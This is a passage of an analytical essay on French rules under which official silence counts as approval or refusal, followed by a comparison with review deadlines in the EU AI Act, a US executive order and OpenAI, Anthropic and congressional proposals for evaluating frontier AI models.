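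The entries on modified organisms go further than EU law. For low-risk class 2 work, the French draft keeps the 45 days of Directive 2009/41 but makes silence a refusal instead of permission to start, so France's European commitments can hardly have required the exception. The ministry may have thought the environmental charter in the constitution required it, or may have wanted one rule for every class that needs approval. One argument for the stricter rule is that it prevents misclassified class 3 work from starting by default. But it also makes laboratories with properly classified low-risk work wait for an official to approve it.

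### Three years to a refusal

The periods in the draft run from 15 days, for some domestic shipments of the most sensitive nuclear materials, to five years for certifying the highest class of pressure equipment in nuclear plants. An applicant for a mining concession gets a tacit refusal after three years. Under a rule of refusal, the length of these periods has little to do with safety, even though they look like time a careful state would give its experts to examine an application.

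A longer period protects the public when silence means approval, because it delays the date on which an unexamined project may start. Where silence means refusal, it never allows a project to start, so a longer period only makes the applicant wait longer for a decision to challenge in court. A company that wants to take over a nuclear installation could wait three years without a reply before it had a refusal to contest, which would put it in much the same position as claimants before the law of 1900.

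I don't think this makes the long periods a mistake. A reactor takes a long time to examine, and a two-month period would end in a refusal while the specialists were still reading the file. Some applicants would then sue early to protect their position. But it does mean these exceptions put very little pressure on officials, and the 2013 reform was meant to create that pressure.

Where EU law sets a deadline for the authority, the draft uses it. The railway safety agency, for instance, has four months to answer most requests, including those for a train operator's safety certificate. According to the annex, this deadline comes from the directives on rail safety and train drivers. If the agency misses it, its silence counts as a refusal. The operator can challenge that refusal but cannot run trains without being checked.

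### Refusals that appear in no decree

Some procedures already had their own rule on silence, in a sector's code or in EU law, and the ministries dealt with these inconsistently. In *Question écrite n° 69489*, Lionel Tardy, a member of the Assemblée nationale, asked the environment ministry how many of its procedures treated silence as approval and how many did not. He put the same question to several other ministers. The environment ministry replied in July 2015 that about 50 of its decisions appeared in neither list of exceptions. Existing rules already made silence a refusal in these cases, and the ministry considered that the decisions met the law's conditions for an exception.

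Under the water law, for example, a permit application counts as rejected if the authority has not announced a public inquiry within six months of receiving a complete file. An application can therefore be rejected through silence before the public has had a chance to comment. After the inquiry, the prefect has three months from receiving the report to decide, and can add up to two more with a reasoned order. The environment draft listed this permit anyway and quoted the existing rule next to it.

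The agriculture ministry had 32 procedures of this kind. In its January 2015 answer to Tardy (*Question écrite n° 69497*), it explained that a special statute or a directly applicable EU regulation ruled out tacit approval for them. The new law therefore did not apply to them, and they did not belong in the law's decrees. This is legally correct, but someone who searched the decrees for one of these procedures would not find it and might conclude that silence meant approval.

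In early 2015 the government removed the recognition of farming partnerships, in which several farmers pool their work, from the agriculture ministry's list of exceptions. The rule itself stayed the same, and three months of silence on a request still mean refusal. When asked about the removal in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, which noted that the list at least made the exceptions easier to find, the government pointed to a new decree on the partnerships, issued under a 2014 farming law. Nobody is in danger if a farming partnership gets its status by mistake, but a procedure for approving something dangerous could disappear from a list in the same way. Silence would still mean refusal as long as the procedure's own legislation provided for it. If a later reform removed that provision as redundant, silence would mean approval under the general rule.

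These two ministries alone had about 80 procedures outside the decrees in which silence meant refusal. The senators describe their 2,400 as grouped in the 42 decrees, so the total number of such procedures was probably somewhat higher.

### How closely the exceptions follow danger

The replies to Tardy allow a first comparison. The agriculture figures leave out requests that the statute itself excludes, such as claims for money.

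| Ministry | Silence means approval | Refusal: fourth exclusion | Refusal: subject or good administration | Refusal: the procedure's own rules | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, energy and transport | 194 | 233 | 40 | About 50 | About 62% |
| Agriculture | 144 | 28 | 38 | 32 | About 40% |

The environment ministry, which oversees reactors and pipelines, excluded a larger share of its procedures from tacit approval. This is weak evidence that the exceptions were based on danger, because the ministry also applies many directives that rule out tacit approval for legal reasons, even for low-risk activities such as small fish farms.

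Of the first 250 or so entries in the environment draft, roughly three fifths deal with physical danger to people, such as radiation, explosions, toxic substances, and unsafe trains, ships or ski lifts. More than 40 concern nuclear installations or radiation. About a fifth protect water, wildlife and nature reserves, and the remaining fifth involve no obvious hazard. These proportions depend partly on judgement. For example, certificates for ships' officers count here as safety measures because an incompetent officer can sink a ship. Under a stricter reading that leaves out training and qualifications, the share dealing with physical danger falls to a little over half.

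If the same proportion holds for the 233 published entries, about 140 of them concern physical danger, which is only about 6% of the 2,400 refusals. The national share must be larger, because firearms, medicines and military sites belong to other ministries, but nobody seems to have published the figures needed to calculate it. The health ministry never answered *Question écrite n° 69494* (Tardy, 2014), and the interior ministry never answered *Question écrite n° 69496* (Tardy, 2014). Both questions lapsed in June 2017, when the parliamentary term ended.

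Many of the exceptions that involve no hazard exist because tacit approval would be of little use or would hand over public assets by accident. Silence means refusal when someone asks to register a boat, because the owner needs a certificate with a number on it. It also means refusal when a disabled student asks for changes to a course, because somebody has to work out what the changes will be. The same rule applies when a company asks for free carbon emission allowances or certificates for saving energy, which are worth money and so resemble the financial requests that the statute excludes. Tacit permits for cameras and fish farms were also incomplete, but there the missing conditions would also have protected other people.

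A few entries are harder to explain either way. The environment draft includes permission to drive on towpaths and the issue of seafarers' identity documents. It also lists some requests twice, including those to open mining works and to put a breakdown truck on the road. The ministry had to sort several hundred procedures in less than a year, so some entries probably reflect caution or haste more than a considered view of the risk.

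The legal grounds do not sort the exceptions by seriousness either. The looser ground covers both boat registration and an adult prisoner's placement in isolation, which can do lasting harm. The Ministère des affaires sociales et de la santé described this ground in its draft decree as covering the stakes ("enjeux") of a decision, although the law refers only to its subject. On that description, a health official could use the ground for a procedure that is dangerous but does not conflict with any higher rule. So some of the 600 exceptions on this ground may be safety measures, and the 1,800 under the fourth exclusion include some paperwork.

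### Renewals approved by silence

The pattern can also fail in the other direction, when silence approves something hazardous, most clearly in renewals. An operator who wants to store, clean up or shred scrapped vehicles for the first time needs explicit approval, and 18 months of silence count as a refusal. When the same operator asks for a renewal, silence counts as approval. The activity is no safer the second time, since scrapped cars contain fuel, oil, battery acid and other fluids that can get into soil and groundwater. The difference is that an official has already examined the operator.

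Several entries in the environment draft also cover only first approvals, either of mobile units that decontaminate waste containing PCBs (toxic, long-lived industrial chemicals) or of bodies that inspect pipelines or pressure equipment. Unless another rule covers renewals, they would be approved if officials did not reply by the deadline. This saves officials' time, but it is risky for inspection bodies, which may become less competent as experienced staff leave.

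The ministry did not extend tacit approval to all renewals. Silence still counts as refusal for applications to renew approvals for contained work with genetically modified organisms in classes 2, 3 and 4, and for applications to renew permits under the water law. The ministry seems to have considered an earlier examination sufficient for some activities but not others. The draft gives no reasons, so an outsider cannot tell how the ministry distinguished between them.

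Medicines are a more surprising case. Portelli and Sueur list the renewal of a marketing authorisation for a human medicine among the requests that are approved if the agency does not reply, after a period other than two months. At renewal, the agency can check whether what doctors have learned since the first authorisation still justifies selling the drug. If it misses the deadline, the medicine stays on sale without that review. But if silence meant refusal, an official's delay could take a drug that patients depend on off the market, whereas an unanswered application for a new medicine leaves patients where they were. Tacit approval of renewals is therefore probably the lesser harm, as long as the agency can still suspend a drug when it learns of a danger.

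This reasoning doesn't extend to every tacit approval with some physical risk. An application to create or extend a funeral chamber, where bodies are kept before burial or cremation, is also approved after four months of silence. Nobody has previously examined a new building, and a refusal would harm no existing user. The government may have accepted tacit approval here because the hygiene risk is modest and an inspector could correct most faults after opening.

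The government planned to shorten the lists of exceptions. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, it said that ministry working groups would first review the exceptions based on good administration or the subject of the decision, and that a year's experience should allow them to remove some. Starting there makes sense because those exceptions have the weakest legal basis. But the groups would need to check whether removing each one would be dangerous, because some ministries may have used this looser ground for safety measures.

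## What the French reform changed in practice

The French government promised in 2015 to shorten the lists of exceptions. In *Amendement n° 19*, members of parliament later asked for a report on tacit approval and ways to reduce the exceptions, due within two months of the publication of a new law on trust in public administration (Naegelen, de La Raudière and Ledoux, 2018). The law dates from 10 August 2018, and the report arrived almost eight months later, on 2 April 2019, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale (2019).

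### Two counts

Lherbier (2021), in *Proposition de loi visant à mettre l’administration au service des usagers*, reported to the law committee of the Sénat that silence meant approval in 303 procedures before the reform and in 1,148, or 38% of the total, by 2019. Armand Desprairies, who finished a thesis on tacit approval the same year, counted 1,377 such procedures out of 3,009, or 46%.

Desprairies started from the government's internal inventory and removed duplicates, procedures that no longer existed, and simple declarations, for which silence has no legal meaning. He kept procedures whose own legislation treats silence as approval. His columns do not all add up exactly, so differences of a few dozen mean little.

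| Authority | Silence means approval | Silence means refusal | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1,149 | 1,371 | 46% |
| Local authorities | 66 | 133 | 33% |
| Other bodies running a public service | 162 | 128 | 56% |
| **Total** | **1,377** | **1,632** | **46%** |

Lherbier does not explain the government's method, but the government may have counted only the state's tacit approvals and divided them by all procedures, not just the state's, which would make 38% too low. The official data that Desprairies received cover 3,028 procedures, and the government's figure of 1,148 tacit approvals is 38% of that. His own count for the state alone is 1,149. In 2021 the senator Nathalie Goulet quoted a "gross rate" of 34% from the same report, according to the Sénat record. That also fits, because 1,148 is 34% of the 3,410 entries in the uncleaned inventory.

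On either count, the reform greatly increased the number of procedures with tacit approval. Desprairies's figures imply about 400 before 2013, so the number grew roughly 3.4-fold, compared with 3.8-fold in the government's figures. Most of this growth came early, since Portelli and Sueur had already found about 1,200 such state procedures in 2015.

The two senators' figures for refusals are harder to reconcile with the thesis. The senators put 1,800 state procedures under the fourth exclusion, while Desprairies found 582. Duplicates cannot explain the gap, because he removed only 115 entries from the state's refusals as duplicates or abolished procedures. The senators' 2015 figure may have included requests that other parts of the law exclude, or it may have been wrong.

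### What the discretionary exceptions were for

The government promised to shorten the lists in reply to Morel-A-L'Huissier's *Question écrite n° 88473*, which concerned the Sénat's 2015 proposals to audit the reform in each ministry and reduce the exceptions. Besides the review of the discretionary exceptions (those based on the subject of a decision or on good administration), it promised a separate group, with members of parliament, to reconsider the fourth exclusion.

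There were about 600 state exceptions on the discretionary grounds in 2015, and Desprairies still counted 592 in 2019. If the working groups removed any, ministries added about as many. Including local authorities and other bodies, he found 718, and Lherbier reproduces his breakdown by purpose:

| Reason for the exception | Procedures |
|---|---|
| Several applicants compete for the same thing | 183 |
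| Approval would have a financial effect | 171 |
| The authority has to do something, beyond agreeing | 103 |
| The authority has to issue a secure document | 58 |
| The request concerns a regulated profession | 43 |
| Health, including that of children and workers | 36 |
| Running of prisons | 29 |
| Environment and heritage | 15 |
| High risk of fraud | 15 |
| Large numbers of requests | 14 |
| Rights of third parties | 7 |
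| Other, including public order | 44 |

Only 51 of the 718 discretionary exceptions (7%) protect health, the environment or heritage, so most of the safety exceptions must rest on the fourth exclusion or on a procedure's own legislation. A government could abolish most of the discretionary exceptions without endangering anyone, but tacit approval would not work where several applicants compete for one licence.

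### Speed, unlawful approvals and harm

A count of procedures does not show whether applicants now get answers faster. That requires comparing how long authorities took to handle the same kind of request before and after the reform. Lherbier's report contains no such comparison. It also has no figures on how many approvals arose through silence, how many were unlawful, how many the authorities withdrew, or whether any caused harm. No speaker in the Sénat debate of 4 November 2021 supplied those figures either.

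Tacit approvals are hard to count because one becomes visible only if the applicant asks for a certificate, the authority withdraws the approval, or somebody sues. A well-run office could count the files that pass their deadline, but any such count would miss files that had been lost.

Amélie de Montchalin, the minister responsible for the civil service, told the chamber that authorities handled applications for a home renovation grant in less than fifteen days. This is a poor test of the reform because requests for money generally fall outside tacit approval. She also said that satisfaction with the administration had risen from 72% in 2017 to 76%. That rise is hard to attribute to the reform, which was already in force by 2017, and in 2018 the government had introduced a separate right to make honest mistakes without penalty.

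Senator Dany Wattebled told an anecdote about an entrepreneur in his constituency who wrote to an authority three times, got no answer, and finally started his project. The authority then responded for the first time, to penalise him. Senator Patricia Demas said that during the pandemic the state fell behind on files from town councils, and that silence had counted as refusal in procedures where it should have meant approval.

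Lherbier reported that some authorities ask for extra documents to gain time, though she did not say how often. This is some evidence for Portelli's 2013 warning that officials might delay the start of the period. Where authorities do this, the deadline has changed their paperwork without giving the applicant a faster decision.

The claim that tacit approval made French officials quicker therefore still rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, as does the fear that it let dangerous projects through. An absence of reported accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because an investigator who found a polluted stream might not ask whether a project upstream got its permit because officials missed a deadline.

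### The "thousand cows" farm

One dispute, over a dairy farm in the Somme in northern France known as the "thousand cows" farm, went all the way through the courts. The farm operated under an environmental permit of 1 February 2013. The operator wanted to combine herds, for a total of 880 dairy cows, and claimed that the administration had authorised this by staying silent.

According to the regional environment office DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, an inspection on 9 June 2015 found 763 animals, more than the permit allowed. On 1 July the prefect ordered the farm to return to the permitted number, and later imposed a penalty of 780 euros a day and a fine of 7,800 euros.

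The administrative court in Amiens suspended all three orders on 18 January 2016. The state appealed, and the Conseil d'État found enough "serious doubt" to justify the suspension until a court had examined the case fully. Serious doubt is a test for urgent proceedings, so the ruling did not settle whether the farm had an approval.

In its full judgment, the Amiens court held that silence had meant approval, but the administrative appeal court in Douai held that it had meant refusal. The Conseil d'État agreed with the appeal court on 23 September 2021 (case no. 437748), more than six years after the inspection.

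By then the government had published dozens of decrees to settle this kind of question, but a judge still had to work out whether the general rule applied, whether an exception covered the request, or whether environmental law had its own rule. Changes to an existing activity may be especially easy to overlook, because people listing permits think first of permits to start something. Lherbier cites an article of the environment code under which four months of silence from the prefect mean refusal for certain requests to adapt a permit's conditions. Placing a rule like this next to the permit it concerns leaves much less room for dispute.

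An unclear exception protects the public poorly. Between the suspension and the full judgment, the prefect could not enforce the three orders against the farm, even though the courts eventually decided that the farm had never had tacit approval. The case is evidence that the authorities lost control of a permit, but Lherbier reports no damage from the extra animals.

She told her committee that the Conseil d'État was enforcing environmental law for the benefit of third parties, not really deciding whether the administration had been right or wrong. Those third parties could not look up the answer, and a farmer who guesses wrong risks a daily fine.

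### No complete list

According to Desprairies, the government had adopted 69 decrees under the reform by mid-2016, 59 of which dealt with exceptions or special periods. The official legal website had tables of the procedures with tacit approval, and a public service website added a search tool on 10 June. Desprairies still thought the safest method was to check each request against the code and then against every exception.

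In *Question écrite n° 93360*, Tabarot asked the government that year to replace case-by-case exceptions with more general ones. The government replied that the exceptions only gave an appearance of complexity. It relied on the online tables and on the acknowledgement of receipt, which must state whether silence will mean approval or refusal. The receipt must also explain how to challenge the decision if silence will mean refusal, or mention the certificate if it will mean approval.

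A correct receipt is more useful to an applicant than any list, because it covers their specific request. But it has to come from the same office that may later fail to answer. In November 2021 Montchalin promised the Sénat that cases of tacit approval would receive an acknowledgement "in the future", which suggests that many still did not. A neighbour who wants to know about a project receives no acknowledgement.

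The government conceded in its 2019 report that no exhaustive list existed and that neither businesses nor individuals could find all the exceptions on one site. Claire Landais, the government's secretary general, told Lherbier that a full list of tacit approvals is hard to maintain because tacit approval applies by default, so almost any new law, decree or order that creates a type of decision requires an update to the list. A list of exceptions should be easier to maintain, because each exception needs its own text. The Sénat had asked for such a list in 2015.

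### The bill of 2021

In May 2016, several members of the Assemblée nationale proposed abolishing the discretionary exceptions. Wattebled took up the idea in the Sénat, and in 2020 he persuaded the chamber to write limits on exceptions into another simplification law, but the limits did not survive. He then introduced his own bill. He told the Sénat that environmental matters and impact studies accounted for most of the procedures concerned and that ecology should not become an obstacle.

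The law committee examined the bill on 27 October 2021 and adopted none of its articles. By custom, a committee needs a small group's agreement to rewrite a bill that the group has placed in its reserved time, so the chamber debated Wattebled's original text. Lherbier shared his aim and promised amendments. The table compares the bill, her committee's objections and the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à mettre l’administration au service des usagers* (2021), the version that the chamber passed on 4 November.

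| Wattebled's proposal | Committee's objection | Chamber's version |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the discretionary exceptions after two years | Parliament would have to move hundreds of them into statute and might forget some | Allow them on five grounds only |
| Publish two lists that bind the authorities | A mistake by central government could bind a town council | None |
| Give reasons for a tacit refusal on request | The law already requires this | None |
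| Set every special period at four months | Too long for urgent requests and too short for technical ones | Set a maximum of six months |
| Start the approval period when the wrong office receives a request | The right office might receive a request that was already approved | Pause the period while the applicant supplies missing documents |
| Publish requests and issue certificates within 15 days | None to this part | Keep the 15 days |

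The committee's first objection has some force for hazardous activities. If parliament had abolished the discretionary exceptions and forgotten one of the 36 health procedures, silence would have meant approval for applications under it unless another exclusion applied. Lherbier also expected ministries to get around the abolition by moving exceptions to the fourth exclusion.

Two competing lists would have narrowed the government's power. Jean-Pierre Sueur, who co-wrote the 2015 review, proposed one that expressly allowed an exception where tacit approval would harm health safety or environmental protection. The chamber chose Lherbier's list instead, which referred to approvals likely to "manifestly" harm the public interest. Sueur asked what "manifestly" meant. An obvious danger would meet the test, but a new technology whose risks experts still dispute might not. In that case, the government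 could have used the fourth exclusion, which Lherbier's text left in place.

Another item on her list allowed exceptions where tacit approval would harm the rights of third parties or significantly increase the cost of handling requests. The cost ground is looser than safety, and it would have fitted the Services Directive no better than "good administration" does. The remaining grounds covered regulated professions, requests that approval alone cannot satisfy, and requests tied to another request that is already excluded.

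The new rule on missing documents would have helped applicants most. Suppose an authority has 60 days and asks for a document on day 50. Under the existing rule, it gets a fresh 60 days once the document arrives. Under the bill, it would have had only the remaining ten. Officials would have had less reason to invent late requests, but also only ten days to read a safety study the applicant should have supplied at the start.

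The six-month maximum would have let applicants contest some tacit refusals sooner. It would also have halved the time for examining applicants to the register of judicial administrators, who are now approved if they receive no reply within twelve months. A 15-day deadline for publishing requests would have filled a gap that Monot-Fouletier had criticised, by leaving neighbours most of the period to object.

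Montchalin took no position on the bill or any of its amendments. She said that laws were the wrong instrument and that officials should simply answer. The bill was to take effect two years after becoming law. The lower house received it the same day and referred it to its law committee (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à mettre l'administration au service des usagers*, 2021).

### Farming, and the 2026 law on economic life

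Some legislators later tried to extend tacit approval in farming. *Amendement n° CE653*, by Blin, Anthoine and colleagues, would have added a sentence to a farming bill making two months of official silence count as acceptance "in farming matters". The sentence contained no exceptions of its own, which would have raised the question of whether the existing exclusions still applied to, for example, a very large livestock farm. The amendment lapsed without a vote on its merits.

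The largest recent simplification law began in 2023, when the government collected proposals on permits, formalities and delays, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique. The government introduced the bill in April 2024 with 28 articles. On 15 April 2026, the Sénat approved the final text, which had 84 articles (Sénat, *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique*, 2026). According to CNGTC, the national council of commercial court clerks, the Constitutional Council struck down 23 of them in full and two in part on 21 May. The rest became law on 26 May.

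One of the law's planning measures lets more projects qualify as being of major national interest and exempts them from parts of the local plan. This speeds up construction by relaxing the rules a project must satisfy. Unlike tacit approval, it still requires an official to check the project against those rules.

The law also simplifies the rules on medical research involving people, including clinical trials, according to AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-403 du 26 mai 2026 de simplification de la vie* (2026). France cannot use such a law to change the effect of a missed deadline on a trial of a new medicine, because the 2014 EU regulation sets that rule directly.

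The government has continued to issue decrees. According to *Simplification*, a report by the parliamentary television channel LCP, it published a second "mega-decree" in July 2026 and planned a third for October. The second covers rules for local authorities and the state's work in the regions, and among other things makes solar projects easier.

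## Review deadlines for AI systems

The Services Directive and the French reform covered many kinds of permits. The EU has since included tacit approval in the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, for companies that want to test certain systems in ordinary use. In the United States, the debate in 2026 is about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. One question is whether a developer may release such a model if reviewers miss their deadline.

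### Thirty days for a test plan

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including certain uses in law enforcement, border control and the courts. Under *Article 60*, a company that wants to test such a system outside the laboratory before selling it must first send a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market. The plan describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants, length and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, both the plan and the test count as approved.

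This clause gives officials less flexibility than Article 13 of the Services Directive, because it has no extension for complex cases and the period can start before the file is complete. As under Article 13, a letter saying only that the plan is under review probably does not count as an answer, since *Article 76* requires an authority that objects to a plan to give its grounds and explain how the company can challenge them.

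Other rules limit the harm from a plan that nobody read. The company must register the test, so even a tacitly approved one leaves a record, although tests in law enforcement and migration go into a non-public part of the EU database. The authority can suspend a test, end it or demand changes. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it can do so after a report of a serious incident, or if it has other grounds to think the company is not meeting the conditions. A test may last six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more by notifying the authority beforehand, without a new approval. A test could therefore run for a year without any official having read the plan.

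The 30-day rule does not apply where national law does not provide for tacit approval. In those countries, the company needs an explicit authorisation. The 2023 directive on renewable energy makes a similar allowance. The wording works well for a country that has no tacit approval, but it is harder to apply in Germany, where tacit approval exists but depends on specific laws. A company there could reasonably argue that the rule applies or that it doesn't.

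In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation, extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices, which fall under the EU safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's first annex. It left the 30-day clause unchanged. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new testing provisions apply from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

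The EU chose a different rule for products in Section B of the same annex, such as cars and aircraft. Article 60a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests at all. A state that allows them must require a plan "to be agreed" between the company and the authority. The new article copies most of Article 60's conditions but leaves out the one containing the 30-day rule, so a test cannot start just because the authority has not replied. The regulation does not explain the difference, but a self-driving car that fails on a public road can kill someone before the authority can suspend the test.

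Articles 53 and 55 of the Act place duties on the developers of general-purpose models, but no EU authority has to approve a model, even a frontier one, before its release. The high-risk list depends on what a system is used for, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon does not put a model on it. Article 2(8), reproduced in the database ETO AGORA, also exempts research, testing and development before release, except tests in real-world conditions.

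When a developer builds a high-risk system on its own model and the Act requires an outside assessment, the 2026 amendment makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for having the system assessed before it goes on sale. If the assessment is late, the amendment does not treat the system as having passed.

### The American window of up to 30 days

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gives federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

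The agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations chosen for early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The government's access period may therefore end well before the public receives the model.

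The order caps the access that developers voluntarily give agencies at 30 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in industry wanted 14. Because access is voluntary, a developer could offer two days, or none, without breaking the order. If the agencies needed 45 days, the order would not require the developer to wait.

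The order also states that section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. The developer has not asked for permission, so silence has no legal effect. In practice this resembles tacit approval, since the developer can release the model on day 31 whether or not anyone has finished testing. But under tacit approval an authority can refuse before the deadline, whereas under this order the government could not refuse even on day 29.

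The order may not describe everything the government does. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, the government is blocking releases without a published test or a deadline, which is worse for developers in some respects than a licensing law.

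### OpenAI's proposal to deploy "without penalty"

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day of the order. The plan would require government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models, would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

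Congress would set a time limit, but OpenAI doesn't suggest how many days it should be. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy "without penalty".

OpenAI gives two main reasons for this design. The first is to protect iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of versions and learning from how people use each one. A long wait before every version would discourage this, so the plan also calls for clear thresholds to determine when a new version needs another evaluation. The second is to have several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper", and the plan would let developers share models with outside testers before or during CAISI's review.

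A firm deadline also matters because an understaffed CAISI could otherwise delay a release indefinitely without ever making a decision that the company could contest. French applicants were in that position before the law treated silence as refusal.

Unlike the Services Directive, the plan does not specify when the period starts or whether it pauses if the developer is slow to provide access or documents. The phrase "other constraints" is broad enough to include delays caused by the developer. A statute could easily fix this by starting the period only once CAISI has a working copy of the model and everything else it needs for testing.

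Khan (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the plan's title. Under the deadline rule, "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". A model would escape evaluation because the evaluator was busy, however dangerous the model was. Khan argues that this reverses the usual precautionary logic.

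Khan doubts that CAISI would have much spare capacity. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implied funding of about $100 million a year. Running the tests is comparatively cheap, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for scarce experts and build classified computing facilities. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure some of the risks CAISI would have to assess, such as a model escaping human control.

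OpenAI partly anticipated the problem. It would make evaluation compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and it wants Congress to first give CAISI permanent legal status, funding and special hiring powers. These conditions would help prevent compulsory evaluation from starting before CAISI could handle it, but they wouldn't help with a later rush of releases or a budget cut. Until CAISI was ready, developers would have no duty to submit models to it.

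Khan proposes either funding CAISI in line with the number of evaluations or changing what happens when it is late, for example to "a time-limited extension rather than an automatic green light". Unlike the extension in the Services Directive, this one would have to cover staff shortages, because it is meant to deal with overload. Khan does not say what should happen if the extension also runs out.

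Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim. The drawback is that nothing in the system can force a company to halt a release. Published findings may embarrass a developer, and courts may later award damages, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

The deadline matters less because CAISI could not block a release even if it found something alarming. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would have no completed findings to read, and the developer would have none to respond to. The lack of findings could still make a difference, because a company may hesitate to release a model that the government has publicly described as dangerous.

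OpenAI wants federal agencies to ban from government computers any frontier system that has not had a recognised safety evaluation. This would add a commercial incentive to wait for a review. A developer that released a model after a missed review deadline could lose those agencies as customers, unless an outside evaluation also counted as recognised.

### Anthropic's rule on insufficient time

Eight days later, Anthropic (2026), another leading developer, published a framework that treats a rushed evaluation differently. It would cover companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months after the law is enacted, these companies would have to start regularly bringing in an independent evaluator to examine their models for four risks: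 biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

A government agency could then act on specific violations, such as when the evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access to conduct a high-integrity evaluation" or when a model is found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it had corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these as possible approaches, not firm recommendations. It also suggests ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court or barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

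Under this approach, a developer gains nothing from an evaluator's lack of time. If the evaluator needs another month, the developer has a reason to wait or to pay for more staff. But the framework doesn't set a number of days, and "sufficient" is hard to judge in advance. A developer could give an evaluator six weeks in good faith and learn afterwards that the agency thought ten were needed.

The framework also does not require explicit approval before each release. The developer has to publish a report on a significantly more capable model when deploying it, but the evaluator's main task is to review a wider risk report that comes out at least every six months. The agency intervenes after a violation, so if it does nothing, the model stays available. The ban on further models would apply to the developer's next release, while the model with the inadequate evaluation could stay in use unless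 the case was extreme.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended compulsory testing in an essay published alongside the framework. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, and would model their regulation on agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he argued that the June order should go further and make testing for the four risks mandatory.

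In November he also proposed a waiting period, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. The proposal addresses a danger that arises inside the company, before the public can use the model. A fixed wait protects the public only if somebody uses the time to test the model and can act on the results.

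### Three models and two teams

To see how the proposals would handle an overloaded evaluator, suppose the law sets a 30-day limit, each evaluation takes 20 days, and the evaluator has two teams that can each test one model at a time. If three developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish two evaluations on day 20 and the third on day 40, 10 days past the limit.

Under OpenAI's rule, the third developer could release its model after day 30, halfway through the evaluation. A 14-day extension of the kind Khan suggests would make it wait, and the evaluation would finish four days before the extension ended. Under Anthropic's approach, the developer could not rely on a 30-day limit. If it released the model halfway through the evaluation, it would risk a finding that the evaluator had too little time.

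If six developers submitted at once, the last two evaluations would finish on day 60, after the extended deadline of day 44. An extension is enough for a small backlog, but a large backlog requires more evaluators or a rule that a model must wait until someone has tested it. EU law has such a rule for work with the most hazardous modified micro-organisms.

### Orders that expire

On 4 June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a broader law for comment (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the 269-page draft would have CAISI certify private organisations to audit whether large developers met their transparency duties. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier models, developed as part of the same project.

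The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires no approval before release and sets no review window. A developer must publish a report on a new model before or at the time of deployment. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the company is controlling catastrophic risks, and within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

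The bill's duty to hire a verifier starts no earlier than a year after the government first licenses one with capacity for the work. Like OpenAI's plan, the bill lets a shortage of evaluators postpone evaluation, but under the bill the shortage delays the whole system, not just the review of one model.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could issue a provisional order quickly, but it would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

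Official silence would therefore end a restriction. Suppose the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, until day 40, which leaves only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If the Secretary never decides on the hearing, no final order can be issued and the restriction ends on day 45. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

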